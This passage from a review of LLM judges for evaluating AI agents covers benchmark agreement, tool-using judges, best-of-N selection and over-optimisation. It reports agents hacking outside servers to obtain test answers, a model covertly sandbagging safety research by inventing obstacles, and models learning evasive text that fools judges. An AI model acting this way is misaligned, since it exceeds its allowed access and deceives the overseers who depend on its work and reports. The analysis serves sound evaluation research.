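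On the flight task, the first kind of judge might reject a good booking because the agent had returned to the airline's home page. The second kind might accept a ticket that couldn't be refunded. A parent would probably prefer the first, since checking a good booking takes a minute and a non-refundable ticket could waste £200. When the researchers made the vote stricter by requiring five approvals out of six, only 5% of the accepted runs were failures, but the vote also rejected a third of the good ones.

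A strict judge is less useful for ranking agents. Across 30 combinations of method and model, the judges that best balanced the two kinds of error produced the rankings closest to people's. Precision alone was unrelated to ranking quality.

### OSWorld-Pro: who agreed with whom

A run of several hundred steps can fail at the first step or the last, and a check of the final state scores both as zero. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the one before. For the flight, the subgoals might be finding a suitable fare, entering the grandmother's details, paying and saving the confirmation. A model wrote the subgoals, and people corrected them.

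The researchers also wanted to catch agents that reach the right result in the wrong way, which a judge would miss if it saw only the final answers. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test.

People then labelled every step of a recorded run for each task. They noted which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible in the circumstances, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced more than 67,000 labels and took over 5,000 hours.

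The study's very high values of Cohen's kappa, from 0.847 to 0.987, measure agreement between two people, not the reliability of LLM judges. The two were an annotator and a reviewer who labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's work. Annotators later revised their labels in response to the reviewer's comments, so if the comparison used the revised labels, the values overstate how well two independent people would agree. The phone study's kappa of 0.957 also measures agreement between two people, who sorted 30 judging errors by cause and agreed on 29.

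The evidence about judges comes from a separate comparison, which uses the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels. The judge in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | F1, person | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
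| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

For whole runs, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Marking every subgoal complete would have been right 65% of the time. If the judge and the people marked about the same share complete, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.87 and 0.90. This is strong evidence that a current model can recognise completed steps nearly as well as a person.

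Judging feasibility was much harder. People found that 15.3% of steps targeted something impossible, such as a menu option that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled only 5.1% of steps impossible, so it caught at most about a third of these cases. With its reasoning turned off, the share was 9.7%, so reasoning made the judge less likely to label a step impossible. If no refundable flight costs less than £200, the agent should stop and tell the parent. A judge that wrongly treats the task as possible will mark this as a failure.

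### How much do subgoals help?

OSWorld-Pro doesn't answer this, because the researchers didn't have the same judge assess the runs without subgoals. The phone study comes closer to an answer. Its subgoal method was one of the two weakest, averaging 81.0% across five models, compared with 87.7% for the simple baseline. Even a version of the baseline that saw only the last screenshot beat the subgoal method with three of the four models the researchers tried.

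That result may be due more to poor subgoals than to the idea of judging with subgoals. In the phone study, a model wrote the subgoals and nobody corrected them, and models are worse at listing everything that matters than at judging what they are shown. Testing one judge on the same runs with no subgoals, with model-written subgoals and with corrected ones would separate these explanations.

Subgoals show where a run went wrong and how much effort was wasted. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with the task. But subgoals can be too rigid. An agent that books through a travel agency would fail the subgoal "open the airline's website", even if it booked the right ticket.

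Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on individual subgoals, but the score they publish for each agent is the share of tasks with every feasible subgoal completed. They report no human check of these whole-task verdicts. The average task has about nine subgoals. If a judge is right about each one 94.1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about all nine in only 58% of tasks. Whole-task verdicts are probably right more often than that, because mistakes tend to cluster and not every mistake changes the verdict.

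The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also belongs to the same family as some of the agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues are reassured that it ranked itself below four Claude models on tasks fully completed. But its verdicts put the three GPT-5.6 models in the top three places on the share of feasible subgoals completed. Human labels for some of the new runs would show whether they deserve those places.

### Judges that can act

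A judge that only reads the record can't check anything the agent didn't look at. If the agent never opened the fare conditions, no screenshot will show whether the ticket is refundable. A judge with access to the airline's website could look up the booking and read the fare conditions.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges of this kind on 516 runs from 155 tasks. The tasks involved searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. In all but the web search tasks, they replayed the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the system, so the judge started from the state the agent had left. The judge could then open files, query the database or click through a document before giving its verdict. The table shows F1 for two judges, first with only the record and then with tools.

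| Task | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

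Tools helped both judges on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. GPT-5-mini's gain was largest on presentations, perhaps because a list of clicks shows little of what a slide looks like.

The scores are less impressive than the gains. The researchers aimed for roughly half the runs to be successes on the file and database tasks, and with that balance a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 67. Without tools, both judges averaged less than that, though they could still have been telling good runs from bad ones, since F1 drops sharply when a judge is too strict. Even with tools, they were only 5 to 10 points above 67.

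A stronger model can make up for the lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and slightly lower than DeepSeek with tools. Shi and colleagues gave tools only to cheaper models in their main comparison because of the cost, so that comparison doesn't show how much tools would have helped Gemini.

The judge's use of its tools mattered more than the length of its reasoning. Accuracy rose when the researchers allowed more rounds of interaction, especially for presentations and text documents. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its average from 72.4 to 76.0, but high effort lowered it to 73.8. DeepSeek did about equally well with and without extended reasoning.

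The flight task would not have qualified for this benchmark. Shi and colleagues left out travel and shopping searches because prices and pages change too quickly for a repeatable test. A judge in real use would face the same problem. If it looked up the fare an hour later and found £240, it couldn't tell whether the agent had overspent or the price had risen. The judge's own actions can also have side effects. If it pressed "request refund" to find out whether the ticket was refundable, it could cancel the grandmother's trip.

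### When success is itself a judgement

Someone can look up whether a ticket is refundable, but if a researcher asks an agent to answer an open scientific question, there is no record to check for whether the agent succeeded, and even experts have to argue about it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further computing power and web access. The teams, who knew the questions best, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

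The agents had done all the engineering without help, so a check for working code and a finished paper would have found both. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

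Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them.

The usual alternative is blind peer review, which removes some of these biases but adds a lot of noise. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if the conference accepts a quarter of its papers, because a second committee would then replace half of those, or 12.5% of all submissions, with another 12.5%. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

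AI reviewers did fairly well in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. The AI reviewers were better at judging the research than the agents were at doing it, but neither agent produced a good paper, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised one.

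In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave five papers by an agent that had chosen its own questions favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, so they don't contradict the rejections by Kirgis and colleagues' experts.

Everyday office work raises the same problem. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standards it expects of people. The October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

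*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In October, Hong and colleagues had given one reason for such gaps between benchmark results and real work, that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

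Grading real work takes more effort than running most benchmarks. Models could do the grading, but a model might prefer its own output to better human work. Wang, Gu and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the phone study and did not find that judges were lenient towards agents from their own family. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference, and the Qwen judge was harsher on its own family's failed runs. Office work may be different, because a judge has more room to favour its own work when deciding which report is better than when checking whether an alarm is set for seven.

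### Low effort that looks like inability

All these tests depend on the assumption that a poor result reflects what the model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI found an exception, which it described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without telling anyone that it was doing worse work.

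The problem would be worse if an agent held back without saying so, for example by dropping an approach that worked and reporting an obstacle that didn't exist. The final state would be an unfinished task, just as if the task were too hard. To decide whether the obstacle was real, a judge would also have to assess feasibility, the kind of judgement on which GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest behind people in OSWorld-Pro.

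An open refusal would be much easier to judge, because the record would show that the agent had declined. If the flight agent reports that no refundable ticket exists, the parent can't tell from that report whether the search covered every airline or stopped after the first. Giving the agent the same search under a different description, or asking another agent to try, would help the parent find out.

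## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to please the judge

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from outputs that researchers collected before they tested the judge. Once a developer uses the judge to select outputs or train a model, the outputs depend on the judge, and its rare mistakes can become common.

Suppose a judge of party cards is always right, except that it accepts wrong dates in very ornate lettering. If 2 in 100 ordinary cards have a wrong date in such lettering, the judge is 98% accurate on ordinary cards. But a generator trained on its verdicts can pass every time by using ornate lettering, without learning to get the date right. The judge could then be wrong about most of the cards it judges.

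A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They first taught the model to occasionally give answers that contained no solution but that some judges accept. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge that was 97.9% accurate in all three runs, but one that was 93.3% accurate in only one of three.

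Which flaw a model exploits first depends on both how often the model produces it and how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of the 256 answers in a training step have a certain flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, training rewards the flaw about three times per step. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest product of these two rates. It was the flaw with the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. An accuracy test on a fixed set of answers can measure how often the judge accepts a flaw, but not how often the model produces it during training.

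Without the deliberate teaching, the model almost never produced these answers, and it exploited no weakness within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which weakness a model is likely to find first, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### The gain from choosing the best of N

The mildest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. Suppose that the judge's score P and the true quality G are jointly normal, with each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that their correlation is ρ. Quality then splits into two parts:

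G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Z is the part of quality that the score doesn't reflect. It averages zero and is independent of P. Picking the output with the highest score selects for a high P but has no effect on Z, so the second part still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore

expected gain = ρ × expected maximum of N draws

If output quality is normally distributed, the best of ten outputs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a perfect judge gains all of that, and selecting with a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with true quality gains half, or 0.77. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves the formula for this gain and confirms it by simulation.

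Under the same assumptions, a judge with correlation ρ picks the better of two random outputs with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67% for ρ = 0.5 and 75% for ρ = 0.71. The table shows the expected gain in standard deviations.

| Outputs to choose from | Perfect judge | Right on 75% of pairs | Right on 67% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
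| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

A mediocre judge is still useful here, but it wastes a lot of compute. The judge in the last column needs nearly 600 outputs to match the result a perfect judge gets from ten.

The judge's own score rises by the amount in the perfect-judge column for any value of ρ, including zero, so a rising score is not evidence that the outputs are improving.

### When more selection makes outputs worse

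The formula never predicts a decline, but real judges can do worse than it suggests. The correlation describes all the outputs, and it may be much lower among those with the highest scores. A card can score highly because it is good or because the judge has misread it. The highest-scoring card out of ten is probably good, but when there are 10,000 to choose from, the highest scorer may be the rare card that the judge misreads most badly.

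Reddy and Karmakar showed this with tiny programs built from six operations. Their crude judge counted the operations in a program without running it. As the number of candidates grew to 2,048, the judge's score for its picks kept rising, but their true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 out of 1. Programs picked by running them reached 0.83. In a larger set of programs, the quality of the crude judge's picks levelled off instead of falling, and a stronger judge's picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

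They also had two LLM judges choose among programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 without running them. The weaker judge's picks had 83.5% of the quality of the best candidate when there were two candidates, and 72.9% when there were 32. The stronger judge's figure fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, which could have been chance. Some decline is normal even for a judge whose scores stay equally correlated with quality, because the best candidate improves faster than the judge's pick as candidates are added.

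Over-optimisation became a subject of systematic study in 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI had one large reward model stand in for people. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the curve

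gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. When N is large, the normal formula makes the gain roughly proportional to d, which corresponds to β = 0. The β term describes over-optimisation, and quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

Training a model on the judge's score can change its outputs much more than selection can, because the model can learn to produce outputs it would almost never have sampled before. Reddy and Karmakar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write short Python programs, using a deliberately simple reward model that scored only surface features of the code. The reward model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The score from running the tests rose to 0.62 partway through training but fell to 0.06 by the end, when the model was writing useless programs about 17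 tokens long.

### Code: a judge in place of the tests

A judge can do damage even if it never rewards the model being trained. Li and colleagues built AutoInteract, a system that creates practice conversations for coding assistants. It takes a programming task with tests and simulates a user who reveals the requirements over several messages. It keeps the conversation only if the model to be trained scores at most 40% on the task and a stronger model scores at least 70%. These scores normally come from running the tests, but in one experiment an LLM judge compared the programs with the reference answer instead.

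| Qwen3.5-4B's score on | Before training | Data screened with tests | Data screened by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems stated in full | 36.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Problems revealed over several messages | 23.0 | 43.2 | 34.4 |
| Changes to real projects | 3.2 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | 21.0 | 34.0 | 25.0 |

Replacing the tests removed about 70% of the average gain. On problems stated in full, the model performed worse than it had before training.

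The judge replaced the tests only while the system was generating the data, so the model could not learn to please it. The harm came from what the judge wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues point out that running the programs catches invalid tasks that a judge can miss. A judge that wrongly rejects working programs, as many do, would also make easy tasks look hard.

### Images: higher scores and stranger pictures

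Researchers can detect over-optimisation in code by running the tests, but with pictures they have to look at the results or use other imperfect judges. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B on different reward models, looked at the images it produced, and tracked several other measures as it learned.

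When the reward came from HPS, a preference model from the same family as HPSv3, the HPS score rose, but colours became oversaturated and measures of whether the picture matched the request fell. When the reward came from a program that detects the requested objects, the detector's score rose, but measures of appeal and technical quality fell, and the scenes became simpler and less varied.

Some faults appeared under every reward, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with such a fault. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs, so training on HPS did almost nothing to steer the generator away from these faults.

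A generator can improve on average and still acquire a new kind of fault. On WISE, a separate automated benchmark, the generator trained on HPS scored 0.359, compared with 0.278 before training, and its realism score rose too.

The same problem can arise with the lettering on a party card. *GARDO* (2025) describes image generators trained using a score for how well a program could read the text in their pictures. The text became more legible, but image quality got worse.

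Picture quality can also decline suddenly. In one run described in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the preference score kept rising while the pictures collapsed into oversaturated colours at around step 160. This happened partly because the training compares several pictures for the same request and rescales the differences between their scores. If eight pictures score between 0.301 and 0.303, rescaling turns the top one into a clear winner, and the generator learns from differences that may mean nothing. Training was much steadier when the reward was the share of pairwise comparisons a picture won.

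### Music: three ways to raise a score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a reward model for music on about 17,500 human comparisons. They then used it to pick the best of up to 32 clips, to adjust the random noise from which a generator builds a clip, and to train a generator on the top-scoring tenth of its own clips. The table shows the average TuneJury score before and after, and the clips' measured distance from a reference collection of 706 human tracks.

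| Use and generator | TuneJury score | Distance from human music |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, MusicGen-large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| Best of 32, ACE-Step | −0.75 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 2.83 |
| Adjusted noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 |
| Adjusted noise, SAO-small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 |
| Training on its own best clips, FluxAudio-S | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 |

The score rose in every case. With selection it had to, because the best score among 32 clips can't be lower than the score of any one of them. In Ma and colleagues' own best-of-N test, the gains levelled off when other judges scored the selected tracks.

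The distances are more informative. TangoFlux, which started with low scores, moved closer to human music, and its clips matched their descriptions better. SAO-small and FluxAudio-S moved further away. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training on FluxAudio-S at a gentler setting, even the TuneJury score fell below its starting point by the third round, because the model trained on a narrower set of clips each round.

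Kim and colleagues argue that this drift is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, since optimising a random score would not produce it. But a judge that only rewarded loudness would also push a generator steadily away from the reference collection. They did not run a listening test of the optimised clips, so nobody has confirmed that people prefer them.

### Text: when the second judge is fooled too

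For text that no program can check, researchers often train a model against one judge and measure the result with a stronger one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed how this can fail. As in the 2022 experiments, a large model, here gpt-oss-120b, took the place of human judges. The team used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, only some of which reasoned before scoring.

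After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects when Liu and colleagues used them to train other models. With the judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score rose while gpt-oss-120b's score fell, which is the familiar pattern. Models trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

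The high scores were misleading because the models had learned to write text that avoided the task while leading judges to score this as the right response. This worked even though the judges' instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a set of creative writing requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. By this measure, the small model ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

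Reasoning therefore made the judges better at imitating gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 is also less independent of gpt-oss-120b than it may seem, since OpenAI made both models. A judge from another developer might have rejected these answers, but it could have weaknesses of its own.

### Retraining the judge

If a model finds a weakness in its judge, the developer can label some of the new outputs and retrain the judge on them. RL-XAR similarly alternates between revising its rubrics and training the writer. Reddy and Karmakar tested the idea by repeating their Python experiment with a reward model that they updated every 25 steps, using labels for 10% of the latest programs.

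| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | Score from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reward model, updated with an LLM judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Reward model, updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| The tests themselves | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Updating helped a lot, even when the labels came from a judge whose estimates were off by 0.32 on average. Labels from the tests worked even better. But each method was run only once, with a small model and a reward model chosen to be weak. The model trained directly on the tests also ended well below its peak of 0.69, so over-optimisation can't explain all of the decline in the other runs.

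A judge also needs updating when new generators appear. TuneJury agreed with only about 54% of listeners' votes on music comparisons from February and March 2026, after its training data ended. Kim and colleagues fitted one correction per generator, raising or lowering all of that generator's scores by the same amount. Fitting the corrections on about 100 new votes improved agreement by about five points, and fitting them on just ten worked as well as retraining the judge on 250. But corrections fitted on 30 votes from those months lowered agreement on April's comparisons from 64% to 61%.

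A fixed correction for each generator can't stop over-optimisation, because it doesn't change how that generator's own clips rank against each other, so best-of-N selection would still pick the same clip.

### Combining judges

Averaging judges helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and their errors are independent. Their average has a correlation of 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/2), or about 0.63, so the gain from choosing among ten outputs rises from 0.77 to 0.97 standard deviations. If the judges make exactly the same errors, the average is no better than either one.

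Hong and colleagues' results fit this. Training on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier improvements than training on either alone, but the distorted objects remained because neither reward reliably penalised them. The researchers then used about 200 labelled pictures to build a judge for that fault, which preferred the clean picture in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to the other two rewards raised the realism score on WISE from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the score for visual appeal from 0.60 to 0.52. Developers can add such a judge only after they have noticed the fault.

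Another approach is to divide one judge's verdict into explicit criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for pictures and reports that a generator trained this way improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the request describes. The paper argues that explicit criteria are harder to exploit, but a higher GenEval score doesn't establish that. In the text experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, and the models trained with those judges still scored poorly.

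### Adding mechanical checks

A check that covers the whole requirement, as good tests do for a small program, works better than a rule that blocks one known trick. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected one kind of flawed answer, and each time the model exploited another kind instead. They had correctly predicted which kind in three of the runs, so a developer could use the same calculation before training to decide which weaknesses to fix.

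Generators can also over-optimise a mechanical check if it is the only reward, as happened with the generators trained for legible text. For a party card, the check could confirm the date while a judge assessed the picture, and the two scores could be combined as in the product reward of Damani and colleagues. The judge's errors would still affect the scores of cards that passed the check.

### Holding back a human evaluation

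The main argument for a separate human evaluation is that a separate AI judge can fail. GPT-4.1 took no part in training the Llama model but still preferred its evasive answers, which a person who had asked for a story would probably have rejected at once. There is less direct evidence that reserving human judgments for evaluation prevents over-optimisation. Human comparisons have confirmed some gains from training on a judge's verdicts, including the gains in Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model.

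Such an evaluation can be fairly small. With 100 comparisons between the old and new models, the margin of error on the share of wins is about 10 percentage points. With 400, it is about 5. That is enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

The human evaluation also has to stay separate from model selection, because using its results to choose a model is another form of best-of-N selection. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that are all equally good and tests each with 400 human comparisons. Each result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear, on average, nearly 5 points better than it is. The developer can avoid this by collecting a fresh set of comparisons for the winner alone.
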